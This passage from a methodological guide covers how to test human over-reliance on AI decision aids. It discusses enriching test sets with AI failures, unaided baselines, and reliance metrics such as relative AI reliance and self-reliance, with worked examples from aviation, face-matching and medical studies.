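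In the other three cases, every plan the pilots chose was acceptable, and the computer often helped. In Case 2, four of the sketching pilots went south into a headwind, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map. An airline that tested only Cases 1, 2 and 4 could reasonably have bought the automatic version for its efficiency, without seeing any reduction in safety.

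The lack of scrutiny that caused trouble in Case 3 was already present in Case 1, but it did no harm there because the computer's route happened to be sound. Most sketching pilots gave the storm more room in case it moved further than forecast, while 18 of the 20 others glanced at the computer's route on a large-scale map and took it.

The study had too few pilots to prove that automatic suggestions made them choose worse. A difference between one in ten and four in ten could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.30 on Fisher's exact test, a test for small samples). Layton and colleagues write that the design induced 40% of pilots to select a poor plan, but one pilot in ten selected it without any suggestion, so 30% would be a fairer estimate of the design's effect. The pilots' comments while they worked are stronger evidence because they show how the suggestion affected their reasoning.

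One failing case also can't represent every kind of failure. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder asked 18 members of the US armed forces to list an enemy's possible plans in three scenarios. In one scenario, the planning tool's own list was badly incomplete. The average quality of people's lists in that scenario did not fall when they used the tool, but a few people repeated its omission (the paper gives the number as three in one place and five in another), compared with one person working by hand. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky route. Testers should therefore include several failures of each type they care about.

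### Real failures or constructed ones

Testers can collect real AI errors or invent wrong advice and attach it to ordinary cases. Real errors are the ones users will face, but the cases where they occur may be unusual in other ways too.

In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from a real face-recognition model. The model misjudged 14 of 200 pairs, and 11 of those 14 showed Arab faces, which made up half the set. Most of the participants were white, and people generally find it harder to match faces from another ethnic group. If participants did badly on the pairs the model misjudged, wrong advice may be only part of the reason.

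Invented advice avoids this problem. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people to find a perfect letter T among similar shapes while a mock AI drew a box around the supposed target. They built matched images with the letters in the same places and the same shades of grey, so the searches were equally hard whether the advice was right or wrong. But a real system might never make the invented errors. If testers reversed an AI's advice at random, the AI might label an obviously dying patient "low risk", and participants would stop trusting it because of an error that would not occur in practice.

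Both methods are common. About a third of the studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) used simulated AI. The constructed errors can be specific. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment in which an AI-generated customer profile made up an answer to a question that could not be answered from its data.

The flight-planning experiment suggests a compromise. Testers can look for a weakness in the real system, write a realistic case that exposes it, and record the advice the system then gives, so that the error is real even though the case is constructed. Because a language model's answers vary between runs, testers can give two groups the same case and show one a sound answer and the other a dangerous one. If a failure is too rare to have occurred yet, testers may have to invent the advice, and someone who knows the system should then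 check that it could plausibly make such an error.

### How far to enrich the test set

*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US FDA's guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images, allows testers to enrich a test set with more patients who have the disease or more cases that are difficult for doctors. But it advises against choosing cases by how well the device performs on them, which is necessary to enrich a test set with AI failures.

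That advice makes sense for a manufacturer trying to show an average benefit, who could otherwise fill the test with cases the device handles well. It matters less when testers report successful and failing cases separately, since adding more failing cases doesn't by itself change the accuracy within that group. Testers still have to draw the failing cases at random from all the failures they know of, because picking the most misleading ones would exaggerate the harm. A manufacturer who needs approval could run a representative test to measure the average benefit and a separate test enriched with failing cases.

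The raw average from an enriched test is meaningless. In the earlier worked example, people using the AI were right in 95% of successful cases and 30% of failing ones. If failing cases made up 30% of the test set instead of 5%, the average would fall from 91.75% to:

*0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 30% = 75.5%*

This is below the unaided 80%, so an AI that raises average accuracy in ordinary use would appear to lower it. To correct this, testers have to weight the two groups by their shares in ordinary use, and they need a representative sample to find out how common failures are.

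This correction assumes that people would treat the AI the same way whether it failed in 5% of cases or 30%, which may well be false. If participants have time, it is better to add successful cases too, so that the proportion of failures stays low. A test with 20 failures among 200 cases has as many failures as one with 20 among 40, but participants see the AI fail 10% of the time instead of 50%.

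### The unaided baseline

The FDA recommends comparing doctors who use the device with doctors who interpret images in the usual way, preferably on the same cases. Without the sketching group, Layton and colleagues might have attributed all four poor choices in the automatic group to the computer's suggestion.

The people tested with and without AI advice also have to be comparable. Matzen and colleagues measured unaided performance in a separate online experiment, in which 21 of 57 participants clicked at random. They excluded those people and then recruited only workers with a record of high-quality work for the next experiment, which included the mock AI. Any difference in performance between the two experiments could therefore come from the advice or from the change in participants. Testers can avoid this by recruiting everyone together and assigning them to conditions at random.

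If each person decides cases both with and without the AI, differences in skill largely cancel out, so testers need fewer people. But people may remember cases they have already seen. In the cross-over design that the FDA describes, doctors read half the cases unaided and the other half with the device, then swap the halves in a later session. The FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks between sessions, while the liver cancer study of pathologists set a minimum of two.

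Kokje and colleagues never showed a participant the same pair of faces twice. They split 192 pairs into four blocks and gave each participant one block without advice and three with it. The block without advice varied between participants, so every pair still had an unaided baseline. But each participant saw only three or four wrong predictions in each condition, so the results for wrong advice depend on many people making a few such decisions each.

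Experience in one condition can also affect behaviour in another. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people classified shapes with a reliable aid, an unreliable aid or none. The aid made them more efficient on difficult tasks when they worked under one condition at a time, but the benefit was less apparent when the conditions were mixed in random order. If users will have the AI for every case, testers should keep each participant in one condition for a long stretch, or use separate groups if trust is likely to carry over.

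### Random order and first judgements

If every participant sees the cases in the same order, testers can't separate the effect of a case from the effect of its position. Case 3 always came after two cases in which the computer's route was sound. Pilots might have been more suspicious of the eastern route if it had come first, or if they had just seen another bad suggestion. With a random order for each participant, fatigue and practice affect all the cases about equally.

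Testers also have to decide whether people should record a judgement before they see the advice. An initial judgement shows whether a person had the right answer and abandoned it after seeing the advice, which a comparison between groups can show only on average. But recording it gives people more time on each case, and the FDA warns that doctors may report too little in the first reading because they know a second will follow. That would make the device look more helpful than it is. The FDA suggests ending some randomly chosen cases after the first reading, and not telling doctors which ones until they have given their answer.

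Hayes and colleagues found no sign that forming an opinion first also makes people less likely to follow bad advice, but they had too few cases to settle the question. They counted five people as copying the tool's omission, and four of them had made their own list before seeing the tool's. Two of the experiment's three procedures began that way, so about two thirds of participants would have done so in any scenario. Four out of five is close to what one would expect if the order made no difference.

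The test design should generally follow how people will use the AI in practice. If doctors will consult it for a second opinion, testers should have them record their own judgement first. If nurses will work with a dashboard that is always visible, testers need a separate condition without it, because asking nurses for a judgement before they see the dashboard would test a different way of working.

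### Who takes part and what they are told

The FDA asks for participants who represent the intended users and warns that a few doctors from one clinic may not do so. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* similarly says that online crowd workers may show how people in general make decisions with AI, but not how members of a particular profession do. How much this matters depends on the task. Kokje and colleagues mostly tested students, but people who match faces professionally also commonly get 10–20% of cases wrong, so students may be tolerable substitutes for border officers. They would be useless as substitutes for the people who judge whether a patient needs emergency care.

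Tests need experts as well as people with less experience, because experience doesn't reliably protect against bad advice. Hayes and colleagues classed five of their 18 participants as experts, and three of those five repeated the tool's omission, compared with two of the other 13. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason not to assume that senior staff will catch the AI's errors. Layton and colleagues also found no apparent relationship between pilots' flying experience and their performance.

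What people hear about the AI's accuracy can change their decisions. Kokje and colleagues told participants that one algorithm was 95% accurate, another 70%, and a third of unknown accuracy. In fact all the advice came from the same model, which was right about 92.7% of the time in the experiment. Their statistical model implies the following accuracy for a typical participant and pair of faces:

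| Stated accuracy of the AI | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 70% | 94% | 79% |
| Unknown | 95% | 80% |

A high stated accuracy made people more likely to follow wrong advice, with little benefit when the advice was right. A test that leaves out the accuracy figure the vendor advertises could therefore underestimate over-reliance.

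A general warning may have some effect too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who received a warning about errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who did not. This is weaker evidence than a change in decisions, because the warning may only have made people more likely to say they had noticed errors.

Participants in a test should get the same information about the AI as its future users. Enrichment makes this difficult, because "95% accurate" is not true of a test set in which 30% of the advice is wrong. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the researchers told doctors that about half the lesions in the test were malignant, so that an undisclosed mix would not distort their judgements. But the FDA warns that knowing a disease is unusually common in a test may change how people read the images. Testers can give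 the AI's accuracy in ordinary use and add that the mix of cases in the test is different. This is honest but will probably make participants more alert than usual.

### The artificial failure-rate objection

The main objection to tests enriched with AI failures is that people adjust their trust in an AI to how often it fails. Someone who sees it fail in a third of cases will start checking everything, so testers will learn little about how people behave when they see one failure a month.

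*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this with 577 US adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid for each attempt to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. A computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the attempt is worth to them.

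People become less willing to use an AI when they have seen it fail more often. The mean bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, and both drops were statistically significant (p = 0.009 and p = 0.028). Whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams made no clear difference.

Bids fell less than would be expected from the failure rates alone. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration should value an attempt at 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids fell by six cents. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected a different success rate. The bids also measure willingness to use the tool, not whether people would notice a wrong answer. Anthis and colleagues told participants after each demonstration whether the tool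 had succeeded, but a nurse may never learn that a "low risk" label was wrong.

Matzen and colleagues varied the accuracy of their mock AI from 50% to 95% and found that people were less likely to notice its errors when it was very accurate. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* likewise reports that highly accurate automation increases automation bias. It also reports that deliberately exposing people to failures has had little success in reducing this bias, which suggests that a few extra failures in a test may not change people's behaviour much.

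Enrichment can also change how common the danger itself is. Adding patients whose illness the AI missed raises the proportion of ill patients as well as the proportion of errors. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of patients with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, they missed only 12%.

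The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so the sessions differed in more than how common cancer was. But Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have reduced the misses in normal work. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling images also missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. Testers who add cases where the AI missed an illness can remove some of the ill patients it flagged correctly, which keeps the proportion of ill patients closer to normal.

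This suggests that an enriched test will usually underestimate over-reliance. People who follow bad advice even when they see it often will probably follow it at least as readily when it is rare. But if they resist it in a test where 30% of the advice is wrong, that is only weak evidence that they would resist it in ordinary use. The test probably overestimates under-reliance, because people who have just seen several failures may also reject good advice.

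### Making the failures less artificial

One reply to the objection is to put the first failure after a long run of good advice. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants first completed a round with only accurate predictions and received feedback on their performance. These participants then relied on the AI more and made more errors when it was wrong. A run of 20 or 30 successful cases could build trust in the same way. Testers can then mix the remaining failures with successful cases at random, so that participants can't predict when the AI will fail.

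Testers can also vary the failure rate between groups while showing every group the same core set of failing cases. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases for one group, 15% for another and 30% for a third. If people do equally well on the shared failures in all three groups, enrichment probably isn't distorting the results much. If they do worse in the groups where failures are rarer, testers should rely most on the 5% group. Testers who run only the 30% group can't tell whether the failure rate affects performance.

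Finally, testers can separately analyse the first AI failure each participant sees. Until then the participant has seen only good advice, as a user of a reliable AI might have for weeks. But each participant provides only one such decision, so the test needs more people. Different participants should also get different failures first. Later failures are still useful if participants get no feedback, because someone who didn't notice the first failure has little reason to become suspicious. Matzen and colleagues gave no feedback for this kind of task, but a test of how trust recovers after an error would need it.

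### What short written cases leave out

Much of this is easiest to do with short written cases, which testers can randomise and repeat cheaply. But the writer of the case has already gathered the relevant information for the reader. A written version of the nurse's story would include the slow rise in heart rate, so testers could not find out whether a "low risk" label stops people from looking for it.

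People answering written cases usually have as much time as they want and nothing else to do. Kokje and colleagues left each pair of faces on the screen until the participant answered, although they note that face matching gets worse under time pressure. Competing tasks may also change which kind of AI error does more harm. In the search for the letter T, missed targets hurt performance much more than false alarms. Matzen and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which people monitored a system while doing a tracking task. False alarms did more harm in that experiment because people had to interrupt their work to check each one. A test with only one task could therefore lead a designer to reduce the wrong kind of error.

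These tests also lack real consequences. The FDA notes that doctors may read images differently when they know that no patient's care depends on the answer. Some may be careless, while others may overrule the AI more readily because a mistake will harm no one. Testers can add a time limit and a second task to a written case, and a simulator can reproduce alarms and interruptions, but neither method can reproduce the risk to a real patient.

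The method Evans and colleagues used comes closest to real conditions. The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests. The researchers gave those cases fictitious names and histories, kept the results out of official records, and revealed that a case was a test only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. Testers could insert known AI failures in the same way, at a rate low enough that the AI seems no less reliable than usual. This works for images that doctors read hours or days after the scan, but testers cannot add a fictitious patient to a surgical ward. For the nurse's dashboard, a realistic simulation is probably the best substitute.

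## Measuring people's decisions in each group of cases

The basic result for each group of cases is the difference in people's accuracy with and without the AI. This shows whether the AI helped or harmed, but not how. When the AI is wrong, one person may copy its answer, while another may notice the error but still not find the right answer. To tell these apart, testers have to record more than the final answer and decide what to record before the test starts.

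### Misses, false alarms and the size of errors

Accuracy counts a missed emergency and a false alarm as equal errors, so testers should report them separately. The miss rate is the share of patients needing emergency care whom nurses leave waiting. The false-alarm rate is the share of patients needing only routine care whom nurses treat as emergencies. Suppose a group has 10 emergency patients and 10 routine patients, and unaided nurses judge 8 of each correctly. With one tool, nurses recognise only 4 of the emergencies but still judge 8 of the routine patients correctly. With another, they still recognise 8 emergencies but send 6 of the routine patients for urgent treatment. Accuracy is 60% with either tool, but nurses miss four more emergencies with the first than with the second.

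Testers should also look separately at dangers that the AI doesn't flag. In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) call the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe "AI omission trust". They argue that the resulting errors are hard to trace, because if the AI flags nothing and a radiologist overlooks a nodule, the hospital's records show only the radiologist's oversight. This is a hypothesis based on a literature review, and they ran no experiment. Testers can check it by including dangers that the AI misses and comparing how often people find them with and without the AI. Karraz and Shahin also think that asking for an independent judgement first doesn't prevent these errors, because without an alert the software has no point at which to ask. That is true if the software asks only after an alert, but testers can ask for a judgement on every case.

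When the decision is a number, testers should record how far off it is. Suppose the right dose is 100 mg, a doctor would have given 90 mg on her own, the AI recommends 200 mg, and she settles on 145 mg. Her error grows from 10 mg to 45 mg, but a strict right-or-wrong count records one error with or without the AI. Weight of advice, a common measure, is the fraction of the distance from her original figure to the AI's that she moved, here (145 − 90) ÷ (200 − 90) = 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if she had moved halfway towards a correct recommendation, so it measures how much the AI influenced her, not whether that influence was good.

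### Why agreement with the AI is a poor measure

The simplest measure of reliance is how often people's final decisions match the AI's advice, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people with the same agreement fraction can differ widely in accuracy. In their example, an AI is right in 7 of 10 two-way decisions, and a person follows it in 7 of the 10, so agreement is 70%. She gets all ten decisions right if she follows exactly the seven right recommendations, but only four if she follows the three wrong ones and four of the right ones. Someone who followed 70% of the advice but could not tell right from wrong would be correct 58% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

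The agreement fraction also includes cases in which the advice made no difference. A nurse who already thinks a patient is in danger will agree with a "high risk" label whether or not she considers it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves such cases out of its reliance measures for this reason. The switch fraction avoids the problem by counting only cases in which the person's first judgement differed from the AI's, and measuring how often the person changed it to match. But it counts a switch from a right answer to a wrong one the same way as a correction.

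### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, divide the disagreements according to who was right. Participants judge each case alone, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. Two ratios describe what they did:

*Relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements that people corrected ÷ all wrong first judgements on which the AI was right*

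*Relative self-reliance = right first judgements that people kept ÷ all right first judgements on which the AI was wrong*

Whatever is missing from 100% in the first ratio is under-reliance, and whatever is missing in the second is over-reliance. Here is how they work in 100 cases with two possible answers, assuming that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it:

| AI's advice | People's first judgement | Cases | Cases right after the advice |
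|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 |

People corrected 15 of the 20 errors that the AI could have helped them with, so relative AI reliance is 75%. They kept 8 of the 16 right answers that the AI contradicted, so relative self-reliance is 50%. Overall accuracy rose from 76% to 83%. In the 80 successful cases it rose from 75% to about 94%, and in the 20 failing cases it fell from 80% to 40%.

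Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" when people with the AI do better than either the people or the AI alone. In this example, people with the AI are right 83% of the time, compared with 76% for people alone and 80% for the AI alone, so their reliance counts as appropriate even though their accuracy in failing cases has halved. Schemmer and colleagues also say that different tasks may call for different levels of the two ratios. In a hospital, the ratios are therefore much more useful than the label "appropriate".

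Reports of over-reliance should also state their denominator. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes an older convention that ignores the first judgement and counts every wrong decision after wrong advice as over-reliance. By that convention, over-reliance in the example is 12 out of 20, or 60%, instead of 50%. Under-reliance changes much more, from 5 out of 20 (25%) to 5 out of 80 (about 6%). A reader would probably dismiss 6%, but people in this example rejected a quarter of the corrections they needed. Ten of the 22 studies in the review use the older convention and ten use that of Schemmer and colleagues, so percentages from different studies often can't be compared. Testers can avoid this by publishing the counts, as in the table above.

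### Why testers have to report both

Each ratio is easy to maximise by behaving badly on the other. The next table applies four ways of treating the AI's advice to the same 100 cases:

| How people treat the advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, successful cases | Accuracy, failing cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0% | 100% | 64% | 76% | 75% | 80% |
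| Always follow it | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| As in the worked example | 75% | 50% | 87% | 83% | 94% | 40% |
| Follow it seldom, and only when it is right | 35% | 100% | 71% | 83% | 84% | 80% |

People who distrust everything the AI tells them have perfect self-reliance and do as well in failing cases as they would alone. A tester who looked only at failing cases would rate them among the best users, although the AI is of no use to them. If over-reliance falls after a designer adds a warning or an explanation, people may have become better at spotting the AI's errors, or they may just be ignoring its advice. The tester needs the successful cases to tell which. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* finds that researchers pay more attention to over-reliance than to under-reliance.

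The last two rows have the same overall accuracy, but the nurses in the last row lose no accuracy when the AI fails. A hospital would normally want that, even though those nurses agree with the AI less often.

Together, the ratios also show whether people can tell good advice from bad. With two possible answers, people in the worked example follow 75% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice that contradicts them. If they couldn't tell the difference, the two rates would be equal and the ratios would add up to 100%, as they do for people who always or never follow the AI.

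This check changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations from the AI, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. So when the advice contradicted their own answer, people followed it 30% of the time if it was right and 28% of the time if it was wrong, as one would expect if they mostly kept their own answer regardless. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people followed 34% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, so they could tell the difference to some extent.

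Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide the loss into a part that comes from following the AI too often or too seldom and a part that comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the worked example, the AI contradicted people 36 times and they switched to its answer 23 times. A perfect judge would have switched 20 times and got 96 cases right. Someone who had to switch 23 times could have got 93 right by taking all 20 good corrections and only three bad ones. People got 83 right, 13 fewer than the perfect judge. They lost three of those 13 by following the AI too often and ten by following it in the wrong cases. Helping these people recognise when the AI is wrong would achieve much more than making them more sceptical in general.

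A perfect judge is an unrealistic standard, because some AI errors look just like right answers. Guo and colleagues treat it as an upper limit and calculate a lower benchmark from groups of similar cases. Separating the two losses is still useful because they need different remedies.

### The problem with asking for a first judgement

Both ratios depend on a first judgement, which 20 of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* collected. Asking for one can change how people work. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people who have already worked on a case are better prepared to question the AI, so the test may underestimate over-reliance. People may also become attached to their first answer and reject good advice, which Schemmer and colleagues suspect happened in their own experiment.

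Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

If advice is visible from the start, testers can estimate both ratios by comparing people who see it with a separate unaided group:

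*Relative AI reliance ≈ (accuracy with AI − unaided accuracy) ÷ (100% − unaided accuracy), in successful cases*

*Relative self-reliance ≈ accuracy with AI ÷ unaided accuracy, in failing cases*

In the worked example, these give (93.75 − 75) ÷ 25 = 75% and 40 ÷ 80 = 50%, the same as before. They are exact only if people never abandon a right answer that the AI supports, and never find the right answer when the AI is wrong and they would have been wrong without it. Wrong advice might lead some people to check their work and correct their own error, which would hide part of the over-reliance.

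People who see a "low risk" label first may never form their own judgement, and comparing separate groups measures the harm this does. Testers can still ask a small additional group to judge cases before seeing the label, to learn how individuals change their minds.

### When some errors matter more than others

Both ratios weight every case equally, whatever its consequences. Suppose 4 of the 16 right judgements contradicted by the AI concern patients who would come to severe harm if the nurse changed her mind, and the other 12 concern minor matters. One group of nurses keeps 8 of the minor judgements and none of the severe ones. Another group keeps all 4 severe ones and 4 minor ones. Relative self-reliance is 50% for both groups. If a minor error causes 1 unit of harm and a severe error causes 50, the first group causes 204 units (4 × 50 + 4) by changing their minds and the second group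 causes 8.

Testers can therefore calculate the ratios separately for severe and minor cases or, as Guo and colleagues do, weight each error by how much it reduces the payoff. With only four severe cases, however, any percentage would be unreliable, so it is better to describe each severe error individually.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem in designing tests of how well job candidates work with AI. In its scheme, a serious failure caps a candidate's score, so good work elsewhere can't make up for it. The paper cites a precedent from medical education, where many students at one school had missed actions essential to a patient's safety despite high overall marks in practical examinations.

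### Did people notice that the AI was wrong?

A right decision when the AI is wrong doesn't prove that the person noticed the error. She may not have looked at the advice, or may have kept her own answer out of habit. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, and relying on it, which means letting it affect the decision. People can doubt advice and follow it anyway, reject it without finding out what is wrong, or check it and miss the error. Of the 18 studies in the review's table, only two looked at doubt and six at checking, while all 18 looked at reliance.

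Testers can ask participants after each decision whether they think the AI was right and, if not, what was wrong. They have to ask in successful cases too, because someone who calls all advice wrong will catch every error. People who object to the advice in 60% of failing cases and 10% of successful ones are detecting errors fairly well, but people who object in 60% of both aren't telling wrong advice from right. Asking after every case will probably make people look for errors they would otherwise have missed. Testers can limit this problem by asking a separate group, or by waiting until the end to ask about each case, although people may have forgotten their reasons by then.

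Testers can log which records participants open, whether they consult a source, and how often they go back to the AI's answer. These logs can be better evidence than participants' memories of what they did. In the nurse's case, the important thing to log would be whether she opened the heart-rate chart after seeing "low risk". If most nurses don't open it, a display that puts the chart beside the label might help. If they open it but overlook the slow rise, they may need training or a clearer chart. If they notice the rise but follow the label anyway, testers should ask why, because the nurses may be following hospital rules or afraid of being blamed for overruling the software.

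Decision times can support this evidence if testers compare them within each group of cases. Where the AI succeeds, faster decisions are a benefit if accuracy doesn't fall. If people also decide faster and make more errors where the AI fails, they have probably stopped checking its output. In an overall average, both changes would appear as time saved.

### Confidence and "I don't know"

Confidence matters because it affects what a person does next. A doctor who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis may order another test or ask a colleague, while one who is certain of it probably won't. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants rate their confidence on a seven-point scale with their first prediction and again with their final one. The ratings also help in assessing the four cases in the worked example where people and the AI were both wrong. Those cases count towards neither ratio because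 the AI didn't change anyone's answer, but it may still have done harm if its agreement made people surer of a wrong answer.

A test that forces people to choose an answer can't show whether AI advice makes them less willing to admit uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which people without AI advice declined to answer about 35% of the time when no money was at stake. With AI advice, they declined 1% of the time, and still only 7% when money was at stake. If testers count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, a doctor who goes from admitting uncertainty to giving a dangerous diagnosis gets the same score. Where the real job allows people to wait, order a test or ask for help, participants should have that option, and testers should report how often they use it separately from right and wrong answers.

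### What trust questionnaires can add

Many studies also ask people how much they trust the AI. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements from one to seven, including "I think I can trust the AI." Such ratings measure an attitude rather than reliance, which is a behaviour. Someone with no time to check may follow an adviser she distrusts, and someone who generally trusts an adviser may still overrule it on a particular point.

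Reported trust and reliance were very weakly related in the hotel-review experiment. People who reported more trust had slightly higher relative AI reliance and slightly lower relative self-reliance (standardised coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05), as one would expect if trust makes people follow all advice more readily, good or bad. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the task, so following the AI may have increased their trust, rather than the other way round.

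Trust ratings can stay the same while behaviour changes. When Schemmer and colleagues added explanations to the AI's advice, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, while average trust barely changed, from 4.45 to 4.40. Ratings can also change when behaviour does not. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it had an AI label, although the label affected neither their accuracy nor their reliance. Satisfaction is no better a substitute for measuring decisions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes people who preferred searching with a language model even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

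Questionnaires can still help explain a result or predict a practical problem. If nurses reject good advice and report little trust in the tool, a history of false alarms may be the reason, and interviews could confirm it. Nurses who dislike a tool may also stop using it when they have the choice, and a test that requires them to look at it won't reveal this.

Questions with a right answer are more useful than trust ratings for judging over-reliance. Testers can ask nurses to estimate how many of the AI's "low risk" labels are wrong, overall and for particular kinds of patient, and compare the estimates with the AI's actual record. If a nurse thinks one label in a thousand is wrong when the true figure is one in fifty, the hospital can correct that belief. A trust rating of six out of seven, however, could be too high or too low depending on how good the AI is.

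## Analysing the results and judging how much they prove

Once testers have recorded people's decisions, they estimate how much the AI changed accuracy in each stratum. Then they test whether the change differs between strata by more than chance would explain.

### The effect in each group, then the difference between groups

In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), doctors classified diseases of the voice box in 192 patients, first on their own and then after reviewing the output of an AI that analyses sound. An exploratory analysis sorted the patients by whether the AI was right:

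| AI's output | Patients | Assessments | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 137 | 536 | 55.2% | 70.0% | +14.7 points | +6.8 to +23.6 |
| Wrong | 55 | 264 | 38.6% | 29.9% | −8.7 points | −18.6 to −1.2 |

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that includes the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. Neither interval includes zero, so there is reasonable evidence that the AI helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong. Averaged over all 800 assessments, the gain is about seven points.

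The second step compares the two changes, which differ by 23.4 points. The researchers express this difference as an interaction odds ratio of 3.86 (95% confidence interval 2.33 to 6.39). Seeing the AI's output multiplied the odds of a right answer by a factor 3.86 times as large when the AI was right as when it was wrong. A ratio of 1 would mean that the output had the same effect on the odds whether it was right or wrong.

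The comparison between groups is also more reliable than either change alone. Doctors may have improved a little on the second look because they had more time to think, which would make the benefit look larger and the harm look smaller. Extra time should affect both groups about equally, so its effect largely cancels out when the two changes are compared.

The second step, comparing the AI's effects in the two groups directly, is still needed when the effect is statistically significant in one group and not in the other. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) had 228 critical care physicians choose treatments from a grid, with fluids on one axis and drugs that raise blood pressure on the other. Some physicians saw a single treatment recommended by an AI. A good recommendation reduced the share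 who chose a plan one step away from it on the grid from 48.7% to 21.3% (p = 0.003). With a poor recommendation, the share rose from 25.5% to 38.8% (p = 0.09). The direct comparison of these two changes gave an odds ratio of 6.64 (2.90 to 15.2), which is strong evidence that the physicians treated good and poor advice differently. Someone who looked only at the two p-values might conclude instead that poor advice made no difference to this choice.

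### A model for people who judge many cases

Simple percentages treat every decision as a separate piece of evidence. But a skilled nurse will do well on most of the patients she sees, and most nurses will do well on an easy patient. A mixed-effects logistic model allows for both:

*log-odds of a right decision = a + b × AI + c × Fail + d × (AI × Fail) + person + case*

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so an accuracy of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 30% has −0.85. "AI" is 1 if the person sees the AI's advice and 0 if not. "Fail" is 1 if the AI's advice on the case is wrong and 0 if it is right. The last column of this table uses the first section's worked example, in which people were right 80% of the time unaided, 95% with right advice and 30% with wrong advice.

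| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| a | How well a typical person does without the AI on a typical case that the AI gets right | 1.39 |
| b | How much the AI changes this when its advice is right | +1.56 |
| c | How much easier or harder the failing cases are for people without the AI | 0 |
| d | How far the AI's effect in failing cases differs from its effect in successful ones (the interaction) | −3.79 |
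| person | How much better or worse this person is than a typical one | Varies |
| case | How much easier or harder this case is than others in its stratum | Varies |

For a typical person with the AI in a failing case, the terms add up to 1.39 + 1.56 + 0 − 3.79 = −0.84, or about 30% accuracy. The AI's effect in failing cases is b + d, here −2.23, not d alone. If d were −1, the AI would still help people in failing cases (1.56 − 1 = +0.56), but less than in successful ones. Testers should therefore report b + d, with its confidence interval, as well as the interaction.

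The person and case terms are called random effects. The model assumes that they follow bell curves centred on zero and estimates how widely they spread. This lets testers draw conclusions about other nurses and patients, if those in the test resemble them.

Struggling cases need two more terms, one for how hard they are without the AI and one for how the AI's effect changes. Testers can also replace "Fail" with a graded score for how wrong the AI was. This score uses more of the information, but its simplest form assumes that each extra point of error does the same damage. That assumption may be wrong, because people may be more likely to follow a slightly wrong recommendation than an absurd one.

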